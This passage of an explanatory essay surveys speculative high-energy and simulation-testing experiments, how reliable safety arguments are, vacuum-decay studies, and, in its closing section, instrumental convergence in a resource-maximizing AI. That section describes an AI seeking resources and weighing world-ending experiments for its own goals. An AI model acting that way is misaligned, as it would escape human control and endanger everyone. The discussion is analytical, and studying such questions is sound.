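The experiment would be dangerous if it produced a vacuum with less energy than ours. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018) distinguishes two outcomes of tunnelling: a region can expand within the parent space, replacing the old vacuum, or it can create its own space. The first is ordinary vacuum decay. An experimenter aiming for the second has to push a field far from its present value, and nobody knows what other minima the field's potential has. If one of them is lower than ours, the field might settle there.

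Failed attempts matter most because a failed bubble collapses inside our space, while a successful one leaves it. If each attempt has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of success, an experimenter should expect about 10²⁴ failures for each new universe, and every failure would concentrate a very energetic field in our own vacuum. Cosmic rays provide no precedent. Assembling 56 kilograms at the 10¹⁴ GeV scale would require bringing together about 3 × 10¹⁴ particles of 10¹⁴ GeV each. If our vacuum is metastable, anyone able to do that could probably also make a critical bubble of the Higgs field, which needs far less energy.

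The remnant, a black hole of 56 kilograms, would evaporate within about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, too quickly to swallow anything, but it would release as much energy as 1.2 billion tonnes of TNT, about 24 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Linde notes that universes forming spontaneously in empty space would cause nothing like "a large hole in the ground". Those universes need no net supply of energy, whereas an explosion in a laboratory working at the 10¹⁴ GeV scale would release all the energy put into the experiment. Near the Planck scale, the explosion would be no worse than that of a large conventional bomb. As with any other evaporating black hole, there is also the question of whether the remnant could catalyse vacuum decay.

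### The inhabitants of a new universe

Merali (2017), in *The idea of creating a new universe in the lab*, describes the product of such an experiment as a cosmos that might evolve its own stars, planets and intelligent life. If it did, some of that life would probably suffer, and the makers could neither see it nor help. According to Linde, nobody could enter the new universe, take energy from it or send it an ordinary message, because inflation would stretch a single letter of the message across everything its inhabitants could see. (This also counts against using one as a refuge from the end of our own.)

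The makers could influence the new universe only before it begins. Linde suggests that they might select its vacuum state, and so its laws of physics, by choosing the temperature, pressure and external fields. In principle, they could choose laws that do not allow life. But the universes that seem easiest to make begin near the Planck density. Linde expects inflation that starts at a high enough density to continue forever, producing regions with every possible kind of vacuum. The makers would then have no control over the laws, and the number of inhabitants could be unlimited.

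Guth thinks inflation probably produces infinitely many separate universes anyway. The argument that one more therefore makes no difference would also excuse almost any harm in an infinite cosmos.

### Wormholes, time machines and warp drives

Several other proposed machines would also have to violate the null energy condition. One is a wormhole, a tunnel that connects two distant places. Light rays converge as they enter it and spread apart as they leave, and ordinary matter can only make them converge. In 1988, Michael Morris and Kip Thorne showed that a wormhole wide and stable enough to travel through would need negative energy to hold it open. In simple designs, a throat one metre in radius would need negative energy comparable in magnitude to the mass of Jupiter.

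Quantum physics allows some negative energy. Between two metal plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the energy density is about 0.0004 joules per cubic metre below that of empty space. But quantum theory also seems to limit negative energy, so that the more negative it is, the more briefly it can last. Nobody knows how to collect enough for a wormhole.

Anyone with a wormhole might be able to turn it into a time machine. Suppose one mouth travels at nearly the speed of light and returns after ten years, while only one year passes for that mouth. Clocks at the two mouths still agree when compared through the tunnel. A person who enters the travelling mouth when it returns therefore comes out of the mouth that stayed behind one year after the journey began, nine years before entering.

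A wormhole time machine may destroy itself just before it begins to work. As the time difference between the mouths approaches the time light takes to travel between them through outside space, a light ray can go through the wormhole, return to its starting point almost at the moment it left, and repeat the trip. Vacuum fluctuations can do the same, and in many calculations their energy density builds up without limit at the moment when time travel would become possible. Stephen Hawking's 1992 chronology protection conjecture holds that the laws of physics always prevent time machines, in this way or another.

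The conjecture remains unproven. Theorists have found special cases in which the energy density stays finite, and quantum gravity might stop its growth in the others. If the energy density does reach the Planck density, this would be another experiment with no natural precedent. The surge would probably destroy the wormhole, but existing theories cannot predict what would come out of it.

A warp drive would carry a ship inside a bubble by contracting space in front of it and expanding space behind it. Miguel Alcubierre showed in 1994 that general relativity permits such a bubble to move faster than light, but it too would need negative energy. In 2009, Stefano Finazzi, Stefano Liberati and Carlos Barceló calculated that quantum effects would make energy build up exponentially at the front wall of a faster-than-light bubble and soon destroy it. Later designs that need only positive energy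 stay below the speed of light.

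## Experiments that test whether the world is a simulation

If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could watch us and switch it off, unlike the makers of a laboratory universe, who would lose contact with it once it separated from their own. Some philosophers have therefore argued that an experiment could end the world without any physical accident, either by revealing that the world is simulated or by making the simulation require too much computing power.

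### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) states that at least one of three statements must be true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches technological maturity; mature civilizations almost never run many simulations of their own history; or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* conservatively estimates that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times per second. If mature civilizations run such simulations at all often, simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people with the same experiences, and we have no reason to think that we are unsimulated. The argument assumes that a simulated mind would be conscious. Bostrom gives the third statement a "substantial probability"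 but prefers not to put a number on it.

### Proposed tests

Physicists already simulate small systems of quarks by replacing continuous space with a cubic grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if somebody had simulated our universe in the same way. A grid cannot represent waves much shorter than its spacing, which limits how much energy a particle can have. Cosmic rays reach about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing of any such grid can be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton.

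A cubic grid also differs between its edges and its diagonals, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes how cosmic rays could reveal this. Protons above about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV normally lose energy to the microwave background, but on a grid this threshold would depend on the direction they came from. Such a pattern would be good evidence of a grid, although space might be grainy without anyone having made it so. Finding no pattern would not rule out a finer grid or one of a different kind. The test is harder than it looked in 2012, because most of the highest-energy cosmic rays now appear not to be protons.

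Bostrom sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use a method as crude as a uniform grid. Even human physicists now use improved grids that remove its distortions, as Beane and colleagues acknowledge. A uniform grid would also be extremely wasteful. At the largest spacing consistent with cosmic-ray observations, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁶⁰ cells to cover the observable universe.

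Tom Campbell and colleagues propose a different kind of test in *On testing the simulation theory* (2017). When particles pass through two slits, they build up a striped interference pattern, unless a detector records which slit each one went through. In standard quantum mechanics, recording the path removes the stripes, whether or not anyone reads the record. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a simulation might work like a video game, which draws only what a player is looking at. In that case, the pattern would depend on whether the record was still available when somebody looked. An experimenter could record the paths, destroy the record unread and then look at the pattern. Stripes would contradict standard quantum mechanics. They would not prove that we live in a simulation, because a theory in which conscious observers affect measurements might predict them too.

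Campbell and colleagues also want to create situations in which a simulation could not stay both consistent and hidden, and so would have to produce some visible irregularity. They say they cannot predict the outcome.

No experiment of either kind could show that the world is not a simulation. Greene points out that if we live in a simulation, all our observations are part of the program. Bostrom adds that the simulators could falsify instrument readings or edit the memory of anyone who noticed something odd. He says that people with our present abilities could not detect such tampering, which leaves open whether a superintelligence could.

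### Claims that a simulation is impossible

Two recent papers claim to settle the question without an experiment. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated how much energy a simulation would need. Theories of black holes imply a limit on the information that a region of space can contain, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. The results below are for the temperature of the microwave background, the lowest he considers.

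| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the observable universe |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | The mass-energy of about 140,000 Suns |
| The Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | The Sun's output for two minutes |

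The last row uses the wavelength of neutrinos with about 10⁸ GeV, the most energetic known to cross the Earth. An advanced civilization could supply the energy for this simulation, but Vazza argues that it would run too slowly. The computer would have to update the simulation every 4 × 10⁻³² seconds to follow such a neutrino. Vazza calculates that even a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics allows, would take between one million and 100 million years to simulate one second.

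Vazza concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours. He concedes that a universe with very different physical constants could. He generated a million imaginary universes with random constants and found some in which the less detailed simulation of the Earth would be practical.

Bostrom replies that a simulation has to convince only the people inside it. It could leave out most very small or very distant things and fill in details when somebody looked. A simulator with limited resources could run a far greater number of simplified simulations than complete ones, so we should expect to be in a simplified one. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* similarly proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them. Edge and Brown (2026) published a critical commentary in the same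 journal as Vazza's paper, and in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* they say he does not address Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza (2026) answered on social media that he stands by his conclusion. His calculation counts against a complete simulation run in a universe like ours, but Bostrom's argument does not require one.

In the other paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use logic to argue that the universe cannot be a simulation. They consider a final theory of physics that consists of a finite list of axioms and rules for computing their consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete account of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which a simulation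 would lack because it is an algorithm.

*Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* objects that a computer can run a system even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. For example, any laptop can run the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, but no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether the cells will eventually all switch off. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature does something no computer can do, but their framework assumes it. *The Meta Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) argues that appealing to non-algorithmic understanding means giving up physics. Even a mostly favourable letter, *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, asks for the idea to be clarified.

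### Greene's argument against testing

Neither paper rules out the kind of simulation Bostrom describes, so the possible danger of testing for one remains. Preston Greene's argument has five premises:

1. If we live in a simulation of the simulators' past, it may well be a research simulation that studies how history could have gone differently. Finding the causes of the First World War, for example, would take a very large number of runs with different starting conditions, while entertainment might need only one.
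2. Such a simulation is useful only if its history resembles what could happen in an unsimulated world. If its inhabitants discovered the truth and changed their behaviour as a result, the data would no longer be reliable.
3. The simulators might then end it. Programmers today usually stop a failed program and restart it, because that is simpler and safer than trying to modify it while it runs.
4. A negative result would tell us almost nothing. Greene compares the test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, where surviving one round is only weak evidence that the gun is empty.
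5. The end of the world would be many times worse than the knowledge would be good. Greene thinks that scientists already accept this principle, and that a 0.001 percent chance of disaster at the LHC would have stopped the research unless the rewards were extreme.

If the premises are right, nearly all the value of the test comes from a positive result, which is also the result that might get us killed. Greene concludes that such tests may do more harm than good on average, and that anyone who proposes one should first address the risk. He says his argument needs only finite stakes and ordinary probabilities, unlike Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

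Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that could give a clear answer, though he doubts that anyone could design one. Neither he nor Greene objects to philosophical argument about simulations. People in an unsimulated world would have the same discussions, so they would not spoil a simulation.

### Replies to Greene

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) that simulators would expect a civilization to wonder whether it was simulated. They have probably wondered the same thing themselves, and they could not stop every simulation that reached this stage. This is a good reason not to worry about asking the question, or about running tests that find no evidence of a simulation. The argument is less reassuring about a test that does find evidence, because a correct positive result can occur only in a simulation.

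Other critics deny that a positive result would spoil the simulators' research. People would still have jobs, wars and a changing climate to deal with. Many already believe that a god made the world, and they live much like everybody else. An unsimulated civilization could also come to believe that it was simulated because of a faulty experiment. Simulators who wanted to know what would happen next in that civilization could learn it from a simulation whose inhabitants reached the same belief through a sound experiment.

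The simulators might also live in a simulation. Suppose there are three levels, with an unsimulated world at the bottom and two simulated worlds above it. If we are equally likely to be in either simulated world, there is a 50 percent chance that our simulators are simulated too, and the chance rises with the number of levels. Simulators who suspected this would have a strong interest in what happens to a civilization that discovers it is simulated.

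These critics add that such simulators might end worlds that seemed unlikely to make the discovery. A rule against any action that might lead to destruction would then forbid both running the test and refusing to run it. Greene himself mentions that simulators might reward a successful test, for example by moving everyone to a better world, but he considers this close to "speculative theology". In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson wrote about how to behave if simulators are watching, and Bostrom judges the considerations in that paper weak and partly offset by others.

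Greene could answer that programmers commonly stop a spoiled program, while nobody has comparable evidence for rewards or for simulators who punish a lack of curiosity. But the habits of today's programmers are poor evidence of what an unknown civilization would do. The replies make his third premise much less likely, though they don't show that it is false.

### Shutdown because of cost

A simulation could also end because its inhabitants used too much computing power. Everything they compute ultimately runs on the simulators' machine. If a civilization ran a thousand simulations, and the people in each ran a thousand more, and so on, the third level would contain a billion. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that even one technologically mature civilization might take too much computing power to simulate, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become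 one. He now adds that simulators could limit our computing instead, and that the people in a simulation could continue to exist after it ends.

Greene thinks running simulations of our own history would be riskier than other heavy computing, because simulations within simulations can multiply without limit. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who can run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, her program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. If she runs the program, and the unsimulated Margaret reasons as she does, there are millions of simulated Margarets facing the same choice, and she is almost certainly one of them. Suppose the results are worth +1 to an unsimulated Margaret and being ended is worth −1 to a simulated one. The expected value is then nearly −1 for running the program and 0 for refraining.

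That calculation treats her choice as evidence about which world she is in. If she instead considers only what her choice causes, as some philosophers say she should, her reasoning never settles. The more confident she is that she will refrain, the less likely she is to be simulated and the safer it seems to run the program. But once she leans towards running it, it seems dangerous again. A superintelligence deciding whether to simulate its creators' history would face a similar problem. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we probably do live in a simulation, but disputes that running simulations ourselves must make this more likely.

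High-energy experiments might also increase the computation needed to run the simulation. By Vazza's method, the information needed to simulate a region grows as the square of the highest energy the simulation must reproduce. Going from 10⁸ GeV to the Planck energy would multiply it by about 10²². Simulators could avoid most of this increase by computing the extra detail only at the point of collision, so a few collisions at a Planck collider would probably require less additional computation than a solar system full of computers would.

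### Why neither nature nor physics can settle the risk

The cosmic-ray argument works because natural and artificial collisions obey the same laws. It provides some reassurance about the computation an experiment would require, since any simulation of our world has already handled the most energetic cosmic rays. But cosmic rays do not show a civilization that it is simulated, and no known natural process runs simulations on computers. Other civilizations might have discovered that they were simulated or run simulations of their own, but we have not found any other civilizations. If one of them had caused the end of a simulation that included us, we could not have observed it.

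A superintelligence could not calculate the risk of a test from physics either. It would have to multiply the chance that the world is a simulation, the chance that the test would reveal it, and the chance that the simulators would respond by ending it. If those chances are one in three, one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the risk is about three in a million. If the last chance is instead one in a billion, the risk is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. No measurement favours either figure, because the simulators' response depends on their motives and on how they wrote their program. The laws of physics inside a simulation are part of that program, and the simulators' own world might have different ones.

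A complete theory of quantum gravity might one day give the probability that a Planck-scale collision destroys the vacuum. It would not reveal what the simulators want, so any estimate of their aims would remain a judgement. How to weigh a hazard that has no model is a separate problem. A superintelligence could ask why it would run simulations itself and when it would end them. It could also simulate its own civilization's history and study how the inhabitants behave, but Greene argues that doing so would itself risk a shutdown.

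## How small a risk a superintelligence could establish by theory

A superintelligence could calculate physical risks, and some published figures for these are extremely small. Physicists put the chance that ten years of running RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 study of stable black holes, said in Oxford that the chance of the LHC causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such figures are correct only if the reasoning behind them is correct, and nobody can be certain enough of an argument to support a probability that small.

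### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true. A safety study calculates only P(X|A).

Suppose a study puts the chance that an experiment causes disaster at 10⁻²⁰, arguments of similar quality fail one time in a thousand, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the argument fails. The case where the argument holds then adds about 10⁻²⁰ to the total risk, and the case where it fails adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, which is a hundred trillion times the study's figure. A better calculation that lowered the study's figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would not noticeably change the total.

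Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and under one statistical model the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The supernova bound on strangelets takes about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

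Most of these rates come from medicine, and physicists may be more careful. But the literature on extreme experiments also contains mistakes. Casher and Nussinov overestimated the mass of a rocket by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰, and Strumia's largest estimate of collisions inside cosmic-ray sources required more energy than a neutron star could supply.

Most mistakes do not turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. For example, a corrected formula made the calculated decay rate of the Higgs vacuum a million times higher, but the vacuum's expected lifetime is still vastly longer than the age of the universe. The important unknown is therefore P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea of its value for the LHC. They calculated that it would have to be below 0.15 percent if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000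 chance of failing, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The record of natural collisions helps to justify such a low figure for the LHC, because it limits the risk even if the theory of black holes or strangelets is wrong. There is no such record for Planck-scale collisions, so the one in a thousand used above is only a guess.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that a dropped pencil will not destroy the world. They say that it has no plausible way of doing this, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. Their argument works for pencils, but it is harder to apply to new physics, because we use theory to decide which dangers are plausible, and the theory may be wrong.

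Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument could be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take the study's figure at face value, the remaining 10 percent leaves a risk of 10⁻⁷ in the example.

### Two calculations from the nuclear age

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A hot enough fireball would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946 and concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the hot air would always lose more energy than it gained, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

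Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that every pair that touched would react. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains, though by a factor of less than three at the most dangerous temperatures. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air that much, and the hot electrons would have lost further energy to light. The scientists still called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some way they had not considered.

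Later work supported them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that no explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would require both 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The second case is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States carried out in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died.

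Ord and colleagues blame an incomplete model. They say, as many histories do, that the designers neglected the reactions of lithium-7, the more common natural form of lithium, and that these reactions supplied most of the bomb's energy. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude that this explanation is false. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and Livermore's codes gave similar results. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may instead have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood.

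The experts who designed Castle Bravo, a high-stakes project, were wrong by a factor of two, and for decades the usual explanation of their error was also wrong. An error of that size in the atmospheric calculation would have removed most or all of the margin at the most dangerous temperatures. The atmospheric calculation was still more robust, because the scientists only had to show that the danger was below a limit and could therefore choose pessimistic inputs, while Castle Bravo's designers needed an accurate prediction.

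### Errors that a superintelligence could remove

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. In a forecast of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out their paths. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough for the purpose, the chance that the argument is sound is

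P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

A superintelligence could make P(C) very nearly 1 by having a machine check each step. AI systems already do this for mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated results on ten long-standing problems, with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs had an unproved step. In October, OpenAI published many more mathematical manuscripts, many also with Lean proofs.

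A proof that passes a formal checker can still prove a different statement from the one intended. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model that found the ten arguments also translated them into Lean. Lean can check the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but somebody has to confirm that the formal statements mean what the mathematicians intended. A safety proof in physics would need the same confirmation. It would also start from equations that are assumptions about the world, which Lean cannot test. The calculation that two particles almost never make a Higgs bubble depends on approximations whose errors nobody has rigorously bounded, so a superintelligence would first have to prove those bounds.

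Errors in the model are harder to find because they are often omissions. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups reproduce each result, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" tries to estimate it objectively. A superintelligence could do this on a huge scale. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing the model on smaller and more common disasters of the same kind. Asteroid forecasters can do this because small asteroids hit the Earth often, but vacuum decay has no smaller version.

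### Independent arguments

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance of overall failure, because it may still hold if the first fails. In the table below, each argument is assumed to have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing for reasons of its own. In the last column, all the arguments also share a premise with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false.

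| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, with no shared premise | Chance that all fail, with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

When arguments share a premise, any beyond the second add almost nothing. A thousand copies of one AI would be similarly limited as reviewers, because they would probably share any blind spots.

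Ord and colleagues use Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes at the LHC as an example of safety arguments that combine well. If the quantum principles behind evaporation fail, the black holes should also keep their charge, which strengthens the argument from charged black holes. The evidence from dense stars is needed only if both arguments fail, and it depends mainly on gravity and astronomy.

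Nobody has a comparable set of arguments for a Planck-scale collision. The main reason to think two particles would not trigger vacuum decay comes from quantum field theory with weakly interacting fields. The theory might not apply at that energy, so further arguments from it would add little.

### Errors in the theory

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, which Ord and colleagues attribute to radioactivity, a source of heat inside the Earth that nobody had yet discovered.

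A superintelligence could search for new physics indirectly before building a dangerous machine. *Destroying the universe* notes that no one has ever seen a proton decay, which already rules out some kinds of new physics at energies far beyond any collider. But a new field could leave every existing measurement unchanged and appear only in collisions at untested energies. If its first visible effect were vacuum decay, the superintelligence would discover the error in its theory only by causing the disaster. Raising the collision energy in small steps would help only if the theory began to fail at an energy that was still harmless.

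The chance that a safety argument is wrong limits how small a risk theory alone can establish. Kent's looser standard calls for an annual risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. An argument can meet it only if the chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, is below 10⁻¹⁵. If the two chances were equal, each would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A superintelligence might well be that sure of a calculation, but it is hard to see how it could be that sure of a theory at untested energies.

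We can know some very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, which depend on correct odds of less than one in a million. We can know those odds because we understand how a lottery works and have watched many draws. For particle collisions, the closest equivalent is the record of natural collisions, which covers only energies well below the Planck energy.

### Tabletop analogues of vacuum decay

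Physicists can study vacuum decay safely by using a substitute for the vacuum. Water in a clean bottle, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then it freezes at once. Water freezes by a classical process, whereas vacuum decay requires quantum tunnelling, so experimenters have looked for quantum systems with a similar metastable state.

Scientific American's *Quantum Simulation Shows How Universe-Destroying ‘Bubbles’ Could Grow* describes two of these experiments. In 2024 Alessandro Zenesini and colleagues in Italy reported a bubble in a poppy-seed-sized cloud of about a million sodium atoms, cooled almost to absolute zero. The bubble was a clump of thousands of atoms that had flipped to an orientation with less energy. In 2025 Jaka Vodeb and colleagues used a quantum annealer, a specialized quantum computer, with 5,564 quantum bits that behaved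 like a chain of small magnets. They pointed all the magnets up, then adjusted a magnetic field so that down became the lower-energy direction. Some magnets flipped, their neighbours followed, and the bubbles grew and merged as theory predicted.

Such experiments can expose mistakes in the theory of how bubbles form and grow, including in approximations that are too hard to check by calculation. A suitable analogue might test whether a few energetic particles can start a bubble, which is the main question for a collider at the instability scale. But because the experimenter chooses the analogue's energy landscape, the results can't reveal the real vacuum's landscape at high energies, which is unknown. The experiments also leave out gravity. Alessio Recati, who worked on the Italian experiment, told Scientific American, "We cannot say anything about the real universe".

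### A survey of physicists

If theory and analogues leave the question open, expert opinion gives some idea of how uncertain it is. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 researchers and received 20 replies. They first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 45.6 percent, but the answers fell into three groups: seven people chose 10 percent or less, six chose 50 percent, and seven chose between 70 and 95 percent. Most agreed that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, but they disagreed about what to conclude from a model they expect to fail at high energies. Some chose 50 percent as a way of declining to answer.

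The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause vacuum decay if the vacuum is metastable. Of the twenty people who answered, eleven said 0 percent, five said between 90 and 100 percent, one said 50 percent and one said 10 percent. The paper does not describe the other two answers. Stone and colleagues give a mean of 18.8 percent, which cannot be right. The mean would be 25.5 percent even if the five highest answers were all 90 percent and the two undescribed answers were both zero. Excluding those two answers would raise this minimum further.

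The printed standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, is 42 percentage points, but answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 18.8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 40. The answers as described would have a standard deviation of about 42, which matches the printed figure, and a mean of around 27 percent. The most likely explanation is therefore a mistake in calculating or copying the mean, and the descriptions of the answers are probably correct.

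The corrected mean is still a poor summary, because hardly anyone gave an answer near it. Respondents at both extremes also relied on sweeping principles. Four of those who answered zero argued that if decay could be triggered, it would already have happened. But a coordinated wave of a thousand Higgs bosons is not known to have occurred naturally. Those who answered 90 percent or more argued that a sufficiently motivated civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. But there may be no practical way to prepare a state that those laws allow.

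The sample is small and may be biased. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would present the results as evidence against existing colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear lowered some of the answers. Stone, Wright and Saleh add in *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post on the survey, that scientists in China could not open the online form. They also report that the mean for the second question rises to 36.3 percent among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own assessment highly.

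### Rebuilding a 25 percent estimate

*Destroying the universe*, which appeared in July 2026, puts the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent. This is the chance that somebody could do it at all, which is very different from the risk of a particular experiment. The estimate combines two routes:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The true particle masses and forces imply a metastable Higgs vacuum | 90% |
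| No new physics stabilizes it | 80% |
| **The Higgs vacuum is metastable** (0.9 × 0.8, rounded down) | **70%** |
| If so, somebody could prepare the coordinated Higgs wave | 10% |
| If so, small black holes catalyse decay | 20% |
| If they do, somebody could make them | 30% |
| **Decay through the Higgs field** (0.7 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.94]) | **11%** |
| Quantum gravity makes our vacuum metastable in some other way | 80% |
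| If so, somebody could trigger that decay | 20% |
| **Decay through quantum gravity** (0.8 × 0.2) | **16%** |
| **At least one route works** (1 − 0.89 × 0.84) | **25%** |

The 0.94 is the chance that the black-hole method fails (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). The essay rounds the Higgs total to 10 percent, which hardly affects the result.

The essay and the survey give similar chances that technology could trigger a decay if the vacuum is metastable. The essay implies about a 94 percent chance that the vacuum is metastable in at least one of the two ways, though it rounds this to 90 percent. Dividing 25 by 94 gives 27 percent, about the same as the survey's corrected mean. The survey's respondents were much less confident that the vacuum is metastable.

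The 20 percent chance of triggering a decay through quantum gravity is the weakest number in the table. The essay presents it as a forced guess, made without any known detailed study of the question. Changing it to 2 percent would lower the total to 12 percent, and changing it to 60 percent would raise the total to 54 percent.

More theoretical work could settle much of the uncertainty about the Higgs route. According to the essay, theorists will probably resolve the dispute over black holes, and better measurements of the top quark could show whether the Standard Model's vacuum is metastable, perhaps in the early 2030s. The essay gives very little chance of settling the uncertainty about the quantum-gravity route soon. Even if a superintelligence proved that nobody could destroy the Higgs vacuum, the estimate would fall only from 25 to 16 percent.

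## What new physics would be worth to a resource-maximizing AI

If theory cannot rule out the risk of an experiment, a superintelligence has to weigh that risk against the possible gain. Lacki suggests that curiosity might lead a civilization to build a Planck collider. Even an AI without curiosity might want the results for their practical uses.

### Why knowledge would be useful for most goals

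Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, which he calls instrumental convergence. These aims include better technology and more resources, because an AI with better machines and more energy can calculate more digits of pi or look after more people. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such aims "basic drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Even an AI that wants only 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to keep checking that it had made them correctly, if checking had no downside for it.

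In the standard model of decision-making, a piece of information is worth the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it. This value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the information would not change any decision. A theory of quantum gravity would be worthless to an AI that knew it would build the same machines either way. The model leaves out the resources and risks involved in obtaining the information, which here include a chance of destroying everything.

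One philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence is that we should not give better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires will choose to seek technology or resources. Defenders reply that the models behind this result contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, which are useful because they put an agent in a better position later. This dispute matters less for an AI that we already know wants as many resources as possible, but even then, instrumental convergence does not establish how much risk the AI would accept to get them.

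### How much is left to gain

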